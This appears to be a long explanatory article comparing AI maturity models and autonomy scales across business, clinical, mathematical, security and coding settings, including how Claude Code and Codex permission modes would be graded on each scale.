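Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* adapts the Capability Maturity Model, an older scheme for assessing how organizations develop software. It applies five levels, numbered from 100 to 500, to five "pillars": AI strategy and experience, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organization and culture. The table gives the general definition of each level and summarizes two of the pillars, which Microsoft describes in detail in *Pillar 3* and *Pillar 5*.

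| Level | General definition | Governance and security | Organization and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100: Initial | Unplanned experiments that depend on individuals | No AI-specific standards; unclear ownership | Isolated pilots with little support from leaders |
| 200: Repeatable | Teams repeat some practices, informally and unevenly | Written policies that teams apply inconsistently | Adoption depends on motivated people; training is sporadic |
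| 300: Defined | Documented standards and governance, with clearer business goals | Enforced rules, a central register, and classes of agent by purpose, importance and autonomy | A central team sets standards and organizes training |
| 400: Capable | Agents are part of company planning and operations | Partly automated controls, light for low-risk agents and strict for critical ones | Agent-assisted work is standard across departments |
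| 500: Efficient | An "agent-first enterprise" that keeps improving | Each tier of agents has its own controls, support and autonomy | Leadership, incentives and training all support responsible use |

Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells companies to rate themselves on each pillar separately, using evidence of what is consistently true rather than isolated successes, and to plot the results on a radar chart. It then recommends picking one or two pillars and trying to raise each by one level.

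Microsoft warns against combining the ratings into one score, because the result could hide a serious gap. For example, a company at Level 400 for technology and Level 100 for governance has the same average as one at 300 and 200, but may be running capable agents that nobody is responsible for.

### Three other models

Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, also publishes a maturity model for agents. Evans (2025) reported in *Agentic AI Adoption Blueprint Released by Salesforce* that the model was meant to take companies from chatbots to autonomous agents that work with people. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), has a maturity model for generative AI in general that includes agents. The table compares these two models with the MIT stages.

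| Model | Levels | What moves a firm up | The top level | How to assess a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Five, from 0 to 4 | More complex agents, with the data and controls they need | Agents from different systems work together under supervision | Match its agents to descriptions and examples |
| AWS | Four: Envision, Experiment, Launch, Scale | Learning, then pilots, then a few applications in regular use, then many | Departments share reusable AI components | Check criteria in six areas, including people, security and operations |
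| Woerner | Four, from "Experiment and Prepare" to "Become AI Future Ready" | Higher ratings for how effective its AI is | Continuous innovation and new sources of revenue | Score its survey answers from 0 to 100 percent |

Salesforce offers its levels as a roadmap for companies, but each level describes a type of agent. Level 0 covers chatbots and "co-pilots" that follow fixed rules. A Level 1 agent finds information and recommends what to do. A Level 2 agent carries out simple tasks in one area, such as scheduling meetings and sending follow-up emails, and a Level 3 agent handles complex work across several departments. Salesforce doesn't say how to rate a company whose agents are at different levels. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, says its Agentic Enterprise Maturity Model also sorts agents by complexity and helps companies assess themselves.

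AWS writes that "no single level is inherently superior or inferior", since the right level depends on a company's goals. This is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the rest of the guide, which gives companies instructions for reaching the next level.

### OpenAI's five value models

OpenAI's *The five AI value models driving business reinvention* (2026) sets out a sequence in which a business might adopt AI. This sequence is easy to confuse with the five-stage scale of 2024, which ranks AI systems, because both have five parts and start with chatbots. Agents are the third stage of the 2024 scale but the last part of the 2026 sequence.

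The sequence starts with *workforce empowerment*, in which employees throughout the company learn to use ChatGPT. *AI-native distribution* means reaching customers through AI conversations, apps and advertisements. *Expert capability* brings specialized AI into research and creative work, so experts spend less time producing first drafts and more time reviewing them. *Systems and dependency management* uses agents such as Codex to update things that must stay consistent with each other. If a shop changes its returns policy, for instance, it might also have to update its contracts and training documents. In *process re-engineering*, agents run whole procedures, such as handling insurance claims.

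A company can use all five at once and doesn't leave one behind when it starts the next. OpenAI argues that each makes the next easier: employees who understand AI make governance workable, governance allows AI to connect to more systems, and those connections eventually make it safe for agents to run operations. The argument is strongest for the last step. An agent that pays insurance claims needs strict access controls, a record of its actions and someone to handle unusual cases, and OpenAI warns against automating the whole procedure before these exist.

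The order of the earlier steps is less convincing. A shop could sell through a chatbot even if its warehouse staff had never used one. OpenAI supports the sequence with short examples of unnamed companies and reports no data on whether businesses that follow it do better.

### A bank and a retailer

Suppose a bank's only AI is an agent that looks for fraud. It watches card payments, compares them with account and customer-service records, freezes suspicious cards and writes to the cardholders. Nobody approves individual freezes, and staff can only read the agent's log or switch it off.

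A retailer has 400 AI assistants that draft replies to customers, product descriptions and stock orders. They take no action on a suggestion until an employee accepts it. The retailer keeps a register of the assistants, and every department trains its staff to use them.

| Scale | Bank | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L5, observer | L1, operator |
| Microsoft, organization and culture | Level 100 | About Level 400 |
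| AWS | No clear level | Probably Level 4 |
| Salesforce | Level 3 | Level 1 |

The retailer ranks as more mature on Microsoft's organization pillar and on the AWS model because its people use AI everywhere and have organized themselves around it. The bank is hard to place on the AWS model. It has an AI application in regular use, as Level 3 requires, but no training program, which is a criterion for Level 2. Level 3 also requires a defined process for involving people in AI decisions, so the agent's independence may even count against the bank. The bank ranks higher on the Salesforce model because that model's levels grade agents.

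Maturity has little to do with autonomy, as changes at either company would show. If the bank gave 3,000 employees chat assistants and good training, it would become more mature, but its fraud agent would be as independent as before. If the retailer let all 400 assistants act without approval, their autonomy would rise sharply, but the retailer's governance rating might well fall, because Microsoft expects mature companies to control a stock-ordering agent more strictly than one that writes product descriptions.

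Even if a company is at Level 500 for governance, a customer cannot tell from that level whether a person checks a particular agent. Microsoft describes companies at that level as giving different agents different amounts of autonomy, so the same company could have some agents at L1 and others at L5.

A company's maturity still affects how much autonomy it *should* allow. Microsoft advises companies at Level 400 to prepare for more autonomous agents by setting clear limits and deciding when a person must step in. By this reasoning, the retailer is better prepared than the bank to give its agents independence, although only the bank has done so. However, the German organization appliedAI (2026) lists over-automation as a typical failure of highly mature companies, which may give agents work that people cannot yet oversee well enough.

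### Do the levels predict results?

The MIT surveys provide the best evidence. *Building Enterprise AI Maturity* (Weill, Woerner and Sebastian, 2024) used answers from 721 companies in October 2022 and found that financial performance was better at each higher stage. The paper notes that these results mainly concern analytical AI, so we can learn little from them about agents. Woerner and her colleagues surveyed another 152 companies in 2025, when many were using generative AI and trying out agents. The last two columns show the average difference from each company's industry in 2024, in percentage points.

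| Stage | Share of companies, 2022 | Share of companies, 2025 | Growth | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Experiment and Prepare | 28% | 13% | −26.5 | −15.1 |
| 2: Build Pilots and Capabilities | 34% | 23% | −6.8 | −1.4 |
| 3: Develop AI Ways of Working | 31% | 46% | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| 4: Become AI Future Ready | 7% | 18% | +13.9 | +9.9 |

Woerner concludes that moving from stage 2 to stage 3 has the greatest financial impact, but the largest differences in profit and growth are between stages 1 and 2. Profit differs by 13.7 points between those stages and by only 2.2 points between stages 2 and 3. She may mean that the average company overtakes its industry at stage 3.

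The way the researchers assigned companies to stages is a bigger problem. They used respondents' ratings of how effective AI was at improving operations, improving customers' experience and supporting relationships with other businesses. A company reached stage 4 only with a perfect score. The stage therefore includes a judgment of AI's results, and a manager whose company is growing quickly may rate everything about it generously. Profitable companies can also afford more AI. The 2025 survey had only about 20 companies in stage 1, and it compared companies at one time instead of following them as they matured.

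Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 432 people in six countries in late 2024 and used seven questions to rate their organizations from Level 1 to Level 5. Among leaders of high-maturity organizations, 45 percent said their AI projects stayed in use for at least three years, compared with 20 percent at low-maturity ones. Maturity may help projects last, or companies may become mature by running projects for a long time. Few of the projects can have used agents like those of 2026, because ChatGPT was only about two years old when Gartner ran the survey.

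Microsoft's *Agent Readiness Framework* uses a September 2025 survey of 500 decision-makers and influencers at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $1 billion in revenue. Respondents rated their companies on 25 statements, such as whether leaders had communicated a clear vision for AI. Companies in the top 30 percent for both strategy and execution reported taking an average of 5.9 months to move agents beyond pilots, compared with 15 months for companies outside the top 30 percent on both measures. Microsoft combined the answers into an overall readiness score, although it advises elsewhere against reducing maturity to a single number.

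The same people supplied the ratings and the timelines, and Microsoft warns of self-reporting bias. About 20 percent of companies were in the top group on both strategy and execution, compared with the 9 percent expected if the two scores were unrelated. Well-run companies may be good at both, but optimistic respondents would produce the same pattern. Moving quickly beyond the pilot also doesn't show that the agents were useful, and a company might move even faster by skipping safety tests.

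Companies may overrate themselves when they choose their own level. LXT, a supplier of AI training data, surveyed more than 300 American companies in late 2023 and early 2024 and reported that 72 percent placed themselves at one of the higher levels of Gartner's model. Deloitte used its own four levels to analyze a 2025 survey of nearly 550 leaders and found that mature adopters devote significant digital budgets to earning revenue from AI. This finding describes how they spend money more than how much they earn.

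### What the publishers sell

Most of these publishers profit when a company moves up a level. Microsoft's suggestions for leaving Level 100 include trying Microsoft 365 Copilot, and those for leaving Level 200 include training in Copilot Studio. AWS recommends learning its Bedrock and SageMaker products, then hiring its specialists to help build a first project. OpenAI links ChatGPT to the first of its value models and Codex to the fourth. The trade site Salesforce Ben welcomed the Salesforce model as guidance that customers had lacked since the company released Agentforce, its agent product.

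Vendors can also use the models to find potential customers. Readers must fill in a form about themselves to get Microsoft's *The Agent Readiness Framework*, an e-book about the survey. SiliconANGLE's *Deloitte launches toolkit to help organizations move from AI experimentation* (2026) reports that Deloitte described many organizations as still early in their AI maturity when it introduced a package of advice and software. MIT's research center doesn't sell AI products, but its funders include consultancies such as PwC and Cognizant.

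This interest probably affects what counts as progress. A company makes a good decision if it tests an agent, finds that ordinary software does the job more cheaply and drops the agent. That decision would earn it little credit on the AWS model, where higher levels require more AI applications in use. appliedAI is more balanced, since it describes mature companies as deliberately retiring low-value uses of AI.

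Much of the advice is useful for any vendor's agents. At Level 100, Microsoft tells companies to decide who may create and share agents, give each agent an owner, keep basic logs, let users report problems and write a procedure for incidents. A company can do all of this without working out its level. For example, if the retailer found from its register that 60 of its 400 assistants belonged to people who had left, it would know to fix those that week.

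## Scales that grade a single action or result

The bank's fraud agent is at L5 when it freezes a card. If it could also close accounts, the bank might want a person to approve each closure, and the agent as a whole would then have no single level. Some authors avoid this problem by grading something smaller than a system, such as one action, one kind of task or one finished result.

### The clinical autonomy gradient

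*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for AI that helps treat patients. The Journal of Medical Internet Research published it as a viewpoint article on November 24. Liu and Liu use examples to show how to classify a system's actions, not as evidence that any system is safe.

- **A0, informational support:** the system presents information.
- **A1, advisory decision support:** it recommends what to do.
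- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it prepares an action that goes ahead once a person authorizes it for that patient.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it acts within set limits, and nobody authorizes each case.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it manages care and adapts what it does.

A level applies to a "task-action pair" in a particular hospital workflow, so the same action can have different levels in different tasks. For example, a program might send appointment reminders by itself (A3) but need a doctor's approval for every message about a biopsy result (A2).

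The level depends mainly on whether the system has authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorize each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and whether it can change its own scope. The two main criteria do not obviously separate A3 from A4, since neither level requires approval of individual cases. The difference is presumably adaptability, which is harder to verify than the absence of case-by-case approval.

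### One hospital assistant at four levels

Suppose a hospital uses one AI assistant to manage patients' potassium levels. Too little potassium is dangerous, and so is too much, especially for people with kidney disease.

| Action | Who authorizes it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a year of blood results | Nobody needs to | A0 |
| Recommend a dose of potassium | A doctor decides and writes the order | A1 |
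| Fill in an order that goes to the pharmacy on approval | A doctor, for each patient | A2 |
| Book a repeat blood test after a slightly low result | The hospital, once, by approving the rule | A3 |
| Adjust treatment for days and revise its own plan | The hospital does not permit this | None (would be A4) |

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the *action-enablement boundary*. At A1, the doctor writes the order, so she has to think about the dose at least briefly. At A2, a wrong dose can reach the patient after one click. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves 40 orders at once without opening them does not meet that requirement, though she would still count as an approver on the user-role scale.

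Hospitals are already close to this boundary. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports that "Chart with Art", a product from the medical-records company Epic, can search clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. The paper also says that most academic medical centers designed their AI rules for software that only gives advice.

The step from A2 to A3 is the *delegation boundary*. At A2, a bad order reaches the patient only if the software makes a mistake and the doctor misses it, whereas at A3 the software's mistake is enough. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, so the hospital can reasonably delegate booking tests and keep approving the drug orders. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system act alone for some patients and only support the clinician for others, so even the same action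 within the same task could have two levels.

To record these decisions, Liu and Liu suggest two documents. An *automation scope of practice* states what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does. An *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from the setting where the hospital uses the system, and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, if laboratory results start arriving late, test booking could drop from A3 to A2 while everything else continues. Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for an action.

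### Levels, liability and harm

On the day the gradient appeared, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation that divides clinical AI at a similar delegation boundary, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. This category covers A0 to A2. A "directive" system, which resembles A3, acts under an approved written protocol before a provider's review. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

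Utah's draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, so the doctor with 40 unopened orders would presumably fail that test too. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the draft, the company is held responsible as a provider and isn't protected from malpractice claims. The office says the text is "not set in stone". The draft also classifies whole systems, so unlike the gradient, it doesn't settle how to treat an assistant that asks before ordering drugs but books tests on its own.

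Like the control-flow levels, the clinical levels do not measure how much harm an action can do, so *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates impact separately from autonomy. An explanation that helps a patient decide whether to join a trial gets stricter controls than an internal administrative summary, even if the tools that write them are equally autonomous.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu make a proposal related to the gradient for machines that move patients or assist in surgery. A machine must have proven competence, but its permitted authority also depends on whether people could detect a plausible failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the damage. A robot that turns patients in bed might do it correctly thousands of times and still not qualify to work alone if nobody could stop it halfway through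 a turn.

### Grading mathematical results

In mathematics, a scale can grade a finished proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) is by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who worked at or with Google DeepMind. Its lead author is not the Feng who proposed the user-role levels. The team worried about exaggerated claims because only a few experts can judge most new mathematics, AI companies have reasons to overstate what their systems did, and mathematicians had begun to attract attention by overstating how much AI contributed to their work.

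Researchers working with Aletheia, an agent that repeatedly generates, checks and revises proofs, propose grading mathematical results on two axes. The autonomy axis has three levels. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and AI helped in minor ways; at level C, both contributed something essential; and at level A, AI produced the core content without essential human intervention. The other axis grades significance from 0 to 4, regardless of who or what produced the result. The table shows how the researchers graded their own work with Aletheia.

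| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: Minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: Publishable research | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Generalized problem 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
| 3: Major advance | | | |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | | | |

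The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Problem 1051 shows why it helps to grade results instead of systems. Aletheia solved the original problem alone, which earned A1. People and AI then extended the solution into a research paper, which earned C2, a lower grade for autonomy but a higher one for significance.

The combined labels can mislead anyone who also reads medical papers. In mathematics, A2 means that AI produced a publishable result essentially alone, but in a hospital it means that a person must confirm the action.

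Even a result graded A involves some human work. For the eigenweights paper, which calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, a mathematician asked about three families of cases, one at a time, and Aletheia solved each one. People then wrote the paper, because Feng, Trinh and colleagues hold that only humans can be accountable for its contents. They published the exchange in a "human-AI interaction card", which lists who contributed what at each step. The card is more informative than the letter grade, and it links to the original prompts and outputs so that readers can check it.

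The letter also does not reflect the work of finding the good answers. The team gave Aletheia 700 Erdős problems, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other four were new or partly new results. They have an A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them, but experts first had to find them among the failures. A grade for a single result therefore cannot show how reliable the system is.

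Grading on the significance axis involves some judgment. Level 3 is for results published in the top five general mathematics journals, and Level 2 is for results that an ordinary research journal would publish. Peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and the researchers had only submitted their own papers when they assigned them Level 2, so those grades were predictions. Level 2 also covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, and the researchers warn the public not to read A2 as proof that AI has matched them. In the text of the February version, the researchers also mistakenly grade a solution to problem 935 as A0, although they say elsewhere that the solution was already in the literature.

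### Applying the scale to later proofs

*QED* (April 2026) describes an open-source system that received 18 research projects from experts and produced original, complete proofs for five of them. People supplied the statement of each problem, and the system did the proving automatically. The eigenweights paper got an A even though people supplied the question, so each of these five proofs should get one too. Their significance is at least 1, since they are new and nontrivial, and 2 if a regular research journal would publish them. Only specialists can judge whether a journal would, so an outsider can't narrow the grade further than A1 or A2.

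The FullProof system is a clear case of C. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how the AI handled special cases of a problem in algebraic geometry, people contributed insights for the general case, and the AI used those insights to complete the solution.

The same paper reports a result that is much harder to grade. Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a benchmark of research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. The solutions were new to Aletheia and to almost everyone except the people who had set the problems. The result would get a 0 if graded by priority but might get a 2 if graded by difficulty. The lower levels of the significance axis combine novelty with importance, but a solution to a FirstProof problem can be important without being the first.

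In February, Feng, Trinh and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. The Navier–Stokes proof is a likely candidate for that level or higher, and its letter grade would depend on what people contributed. By contrast, *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) grades how a mathematician works with AI. At its top level, the AI runs experiments alone, while the researcher still directs the work, checks the results and decides what is worth publishing. A researcher could work at that level for months without producing anything that earns a grade on the DeepMind scale.

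### Authority over security work

Companies need to record what an agent may do before it does it. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, offers a table for this purpose, with one row for each security workflow in which a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row divides the agent's actions into up to five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class a level:

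- L0, manual: a person does everything.
- L1, advisory: the AI recommends and a person acts.
- L2, supervised: the AI acts after a person approves.
- L3, conditional: the AI acts within limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- L4, independent: the AI acts, and a person audits it afterward.

In one of his invented examples, an agent cleans up old firewall rules, which control what traffic may enter a network. It reads the rules at L4. It works at L3 when it turns off rules unused for 90 days, because someone can turn them back on. It deletes rules at L2, so an engineer approves each deletion. The network security lead answers for the agent's work. The first outage caused by a cleanup is a signal to move turning off rules down to L2. The row expires after six months, and if nobody renews it, everything above L2 drops to L2.

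Zeltser credits Parasuraman and colleagues with the idea of setting levels by function rather than by system. His own additions include the five classes and a strict test that separates a write from a delete. An action is a write if the agent can undo every change in the same system with the authority it already has. Cutting an infected laptop off the network is a write because the agent can reconnect it. Moving a suspicious file into quarantine is a delete because restoring it depends on a saved copy that may expire. If restoring from a backup counted as undoing, a team could make any dangerous action look mild by adding a backup.

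In a summary of the guide for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority. The clinical delegation boundary falls at the same step. Drawing the line there makes sense in both fields because a company can verify it by checking whether the software waits for approval. Enforcing it can still be difficult because, according to Zeltser, few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run freely.

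### Levels derived from the task

PostHog, which makes software for product developers, sets a task's level based on whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Level 3, self-driving mode: routine updates to software libraries | Level 2, agent delegation: rewriting the program that interprets database queries |
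| **Hard to check** | Level 1, human-in-the-loop: making code easier to read | Level 0, agent as assistant: changing the system that turns features on for customers |

These levels set the maximum a team should delegate, whereas the clinical levels describe an existing arrangement. These levels also show how to raise that maximum. The engineer who rewrote the query program barely read the new code, because a machine could check its results. PostHog first ran the new version in the background and then switched over in stages, which reduced the harm a mistake could do.

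PostHog overstates its case in claiming that the right amount of delegation has "nothing to do with the model". Its own advice for hard-to-check tasks includes having language models judge the work, and it expects this to suit more tasks as models improve. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, uses similar questions about the task but adds the AI's record on that type of work. For a well-defined task that is easy to verify and has little at stake, it allows Tier 4 if the AI's record is mature but only a Tier 1 pilot if the AI has never done such work. A model's record on a particular job is a good reason to trust it with that job, unlike its general ability.

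PostHog sells an agent service under the name "self-driving", but according to its *Self-driving FAQ*, nothing reaches customers until a person clicks to merge the code. That final check is closer to Level 2 than to the level the product is named after.

### Precision and its upkeep

Grading single actions makes responsibility easier to trace. If a patient receives too much potassium, the hospital can check that drug orders are graded A2 and ask the doctor who approved that order. If the assistant books a pointless test at A3, the hospital can ask whoever approved the rule. A single level for the whole assistant would not show whom to ask in either case.

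But a single number for the whole system would mislead a buyer or journalist. Reporting the hospital assistant's highest level, A3, would suggest that it can order drugs alone. Reporting its lowest would hide that it ever acts alone, and an average means little on an ordinal scale.

The number of gradings also grows quickly. A hospital with 30 assistants that each perform eight actions has 240 levels to record. Reviewing each level twice a year means 480 reviews, or about nine a week, not counting any prompted by model updates. Zeltser recommends tracking overdue renewals and mismatches between the table and the software's actual permissions, since an outdated table could be worse than none. Liu and Liu want independent studies of the workload, the effects on care and whether different people would assign the same levels.

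Grading actions separately can also hide dangers that arise between them. The potassium assistant's summary is only A0, but if it leaves out a patient's kidney disease and the doctor relies on it, the A2 order may be wrong. Zeltser gives two rules for such combinations. An action that belongs to several classes gets the lowest of their levels, and an agent that may only draft messages must not gain the power to send them by passing its drafts to another agent. To limit the work, he tells teams to start with two or three workflows in which a mistake would be serious. The hospital would start with the drug orders and leave the summaries for later, as long as doctors still check the patient's record before they approve a dose.

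## One coding agent placed on every scale

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users choose how often it asks for permission. The supervision can therefore change while the model and tools stay the same, which makes Claude Code a good test of how the scales differ.

### Two settings of Claude Code

Suppose an engineer at a public library finds that its software charges late fees for days when the library was closed. She asks Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, to fix the mistake. It reads the code, edits three files, runs the tests twice and pushes the change to her team's shared repository.

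According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It can read the project's files without asking. The engineer therefore answers six questions, one for each edit, one for each test run and one for the push. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

In the other setting, she turns on auto mode and runs the job in the background. Claude Code edits files in the project freely, while a second model, the classifier, checks most other actions. By default, auto mode blocks many risky actions instead of asking about them, and allows ordinary pushes without asking. She wants to approve pushes herself, so she adds a rule that makes Claude Code ask first. She answers one question instead of six. According to Anthropic's guide to background sessions, the job continues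 after she closes the terminal and appears under "Needs input" when it is waiting for her.

### The grades and the reasons for them

The last column gives other grades that an informed reader could defend.

| Scale | Manual mode | Background auto mode | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind performance | Level 1, Emerging AGI | Level 1, Emerging AGI | Yes: higher if only programming counts |
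| DeepMind autonomy | Level 2, AI as a Consultant | Level 4, AI as an Expert | Yes: Level 3 for Manual, Level 5 for background |
| OpenAI stages | Stage 3, Agents | Stage 3, Agents | Yes: stage 4 for both |
| User roles | L1, operator | L4, approver | Yes: L2 for Manual, L3 for background |
| Control-flow stars | 3 stars | 3 stars | Slightly: 2 stars for both |
| Yegge's ladder | Level 2 | Level 5 | Yes: Level 3 or 4 for background |
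| Zeltser's matrix, editing a file | L2, supervised | L3, conditional | Hardly |
| Zeltser's matrix, pushing code | L2, supervised | L2, supervised | No |

Genewein and colleagues judged in 2026 that no current model was a Competent AGI, so this agent is at Level 1 for general performance. As a narrow programming system it might be at Level 3 or 4, but confirming that would require comparing it with skilled programmers. The level is the same in both settings because Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do. The setting may still affect how much work gets done. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The figure doesn't measure the quality of those changes, and the keenest programmers may have adopted auto mode first.

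On DeepMind's autonomy table, Manual mode fits Level 2, where the AI has a substantial role only when a person calls on it. One of the table's examples for that level is speeding up programming with a code-generating model. Someone who sees the engineer and Claude Code as equal partners could argue for Level 3. The background setting fits Level 4, because the AI drives the work and the engineer gives guidance. Asking about the push does not rule out Level 5, because Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous AI to consult people when appropriate. But Claude Code asks here because of the engineer's rule, so this is no evidence that it would have asked without one. Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", so Level 4 is the better grade.

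Claude Code takes actions in both settings, so it meets OpenAI's wording for stage 3. A strict reader might also require that an agent be able to work for several days, and many instances of Claude worked on the Bun port for 11 days. The median stretch of work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but that figure mostly reflects the jobs people gave it. A reader who thinks the model can already "aid in invention" could choose stage 4, but would have to choose it for both settings.

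The user-role grades are harder to decide. Feng and colleagues require that the user of an L1 agent manage the planning, and that the agent act only when the user invokes it or approves the action. Manual mode clearly provides the approval. The engineer decided which fault to fix, but Claude Code decided how to fix it. If that counts as shared planning, L2 is more accurate, particularly since she can edit the files herself at any time. Feng and colleagues leave open the boundary between long-term and short-term planning at L1, so their definitions don't settle which level applies.

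The background setting could be L3 or L4. An L4 agent needs conditions for approval that the user can customize, and the rule about pushes is such a condition. L3 would be right if the agent often asked for the engineer's opinion. When Claude Code stopped itself in Anthropic's study, which predates auto mode, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time and to get approval or confirmation only 11 percent of the time. Auto mode encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which favors L4. The setting isn't L5, because the engineer can still send the agent new instructions.

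Claude Code writes and runs its own code, so it gets three stars on the Hugging Face scale in both settings. Mitchell and colleagues call a system at this level a "fully autonomous agent" and describe the system as in control, which fits poorly when Claude Code waits for permission before each edit. Their stricter definition requires the code to go beyond preset limits. Neither setting clearly meets that requirement, so both might instead get two stars, as multi-step agents. The engineer's approvals don't affect the rating because the scale doesn't take the user's role into account.

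On Yegge's ladder, the engineer is at level 2 in Manual mode, because the agent asks before it acts. In the background setting, she writes an instruction and reads the code afterward, as at level 5. If she opened the session and watched every change, level 3 or 4 would be closer. Her level therefore depends on how she reads the code, which isn't in Claude Code's documentation. She would be at level 6 if she ran several background jobs at once, which Anthropic's screen for background sessions makes easy.

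Zeltser designed his matrix for security work, but its classes of action suit this job. Editing a file is a write, because the agent can change it back. It needs the engineer's approval in Manual mode (L2) and proceeds within set limits in the background (L3). Pushing code is a send. It would rise to L3 without the engineer's rule, which keeps it at L2. Deleting an old file that has no other copy would also stay at L2. In auto mode, the classifier blocks such a deletion by default, though Anthropic says the user can usually clear a block by naming the action and its exact target.

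### What the change of setting moved

Switching from Manual mode to the background setting raised the user-role level from L1 to L4. It also raised DeepMind's autonomy level, Yegge's level and the level for editing files, but left the performance level, the OpenAI stage and the control-flow level unchanged. The disputed grades do not alter this pattern. The user-role level would still rise if a reader chose L2 for Manual mode and L3 for the background setting, and a reader who preferred OpenAI's stage 4 would apply it to both settings.

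Claude Code's default setting changed in much the same way during 2026. In March, Claude Code required approval by default before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By late 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy rules. A grade based only on the default would have risen from about L1 to L4 within the year. Anthropic also released better models that year, but the new default alone would have raised the grade that far.

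The grade also depends on the user's own rules, which can let chosen commands run without a question. The Manual grades above assume that the engineer has no such rules, but in June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. About 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside so that the classifier can check those commands. For a user who had allowed everything, switching from Manual to auto mode would therefore add a check on shell commands.

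OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar pair of settings. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in the read-only setting needs approval before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network. In the Auto preset, it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without approval, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Switching from read-only to Auto would again raise the role level from about L1 to L4, while the OpenAI stage and the stars would stay the same.

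However, the two products treat different things as risky. Codex's Auto preset restricts actions mainly by where they take effect, while Claude Code's classifier also restricts them by what they do. Codex's rule could therefore let the agent delete the only copy of an old file inside the project, but Claude Code would normally block the deletion. On Zeltser's matrix, deletion would be at L3 for Codex and L2 for Claude Code. The user-role scale would put both products at L4, so a company worried about losing files would learn more from the matrix.

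Codex also offers a setting for automated checks in which it never asks for approval and can only read files. If the user had no way to redirect it, this agent would be close to L5, even though it could not change anything in the project.

### The scales side by side

The grades also depend on who assigns them. OpenAI decides when it has reached a stage, but the engineer set Claude Code's level on the user-role scale by choosing a mode.

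Three scales in the table do not apply to the library job. Microsoft's maturity model would grade the library as an organization, the clinical gradient applies to patient care, and DeepMind's mathematics scale applies to finished results.

| Scale | Unit of grading | Property measured | Who assigns the level | What the top level means | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind performance | AI system | Performance compared with people, on narrow or general tasks | Evaluators; so far mostly the scale's authors | AI outperforms every human | AGI and safety researchers, especially at Google DeepMind |
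| DeepMind autonomy | A way of using an AI system | Division of work between person and AI | System designers and users | AI is fully autonomous | Researchers, including authors of later scales |
| OpenAI stages | A kind of AI system | Abilities, in their expected order of arrival | OpenAI | AI does the work of an organization | OpenAI's leaders, investors and journalists |
| User roles | Agent as deployed | How far it works without its user | Developer; the user, where settings allow; possibly an outside certifier | The user can only watch or switch it off | Authors of the AI Agent Index; company risk assessors |
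| Control-flow stars | Program | How much the model's output controls the program | Developer | The model writes and runs code, or starts other agents | Developers of agent software |
| Yegge's ladder | Engineer | Trust in agents, then how many the engineer runs | The engineer | An orchestrator coordinates the agents | Programmers |
| Microsoft maturity model | Organization | Readiness in five areas | The organization | Agents are central to a business that keeps improving | Companies adopting agents |
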